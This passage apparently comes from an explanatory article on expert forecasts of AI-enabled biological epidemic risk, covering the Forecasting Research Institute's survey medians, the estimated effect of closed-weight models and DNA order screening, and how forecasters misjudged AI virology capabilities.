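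The median expert put the risk at 0.3%. The institute then asked the experts to assume that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a living influenza virus, and the median rose to 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% when they also assumed two sets of measures. One was a requirement to keep the most capable models closed-weight and protect them against attempts to bypass their safeguards. The other was a legal duty on DNA manufacturers in major economies to screen customers and orders.

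According to the figures in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the annual risk of such an epidemic, and the safeguards remove 0.85, or about nine-tenths of the increase. With the safeguards, the annual chance falls from one in 80 to one in 250.

These numbers summarize opinion, and there is little history to check them against. Transformer points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Anyone estimating the risk of an attack that kills 100,000 has to extrapolate far beyond any such case.

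Respondents also misjudged questions that researchers could check. Most expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. In the institute's later survey about Active Site's laboratory trial, forecasters instead greatly overestimated how much AI would help novices.

In the first survey, the median expert put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. AI did match them, yet the 77 people in the later survey still gave a median of 0.3%. They were mostly different kinds of respondents answering a slightly broader question, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people's answers to hypothetical questions are a poor guide to what they will believe when the hypothetical comes true.

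A median also doesn't show how much people disagree. Parry and colleagues report that in the later survey, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less, while another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times higher. The survey's human-caused category also included laboratory accidents, and neither model safeguards nor DNA screening would do much to prevent one at a legitimate laboratory.

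The 0.4% estimate also assumes that nobody can download the most capable models, but open-weight models now follow the best closed ones within months. If that continues, DNA screening would have to prevent more of the harm by itself, and the risk with safeguards would presumably be higher than 0.4%.
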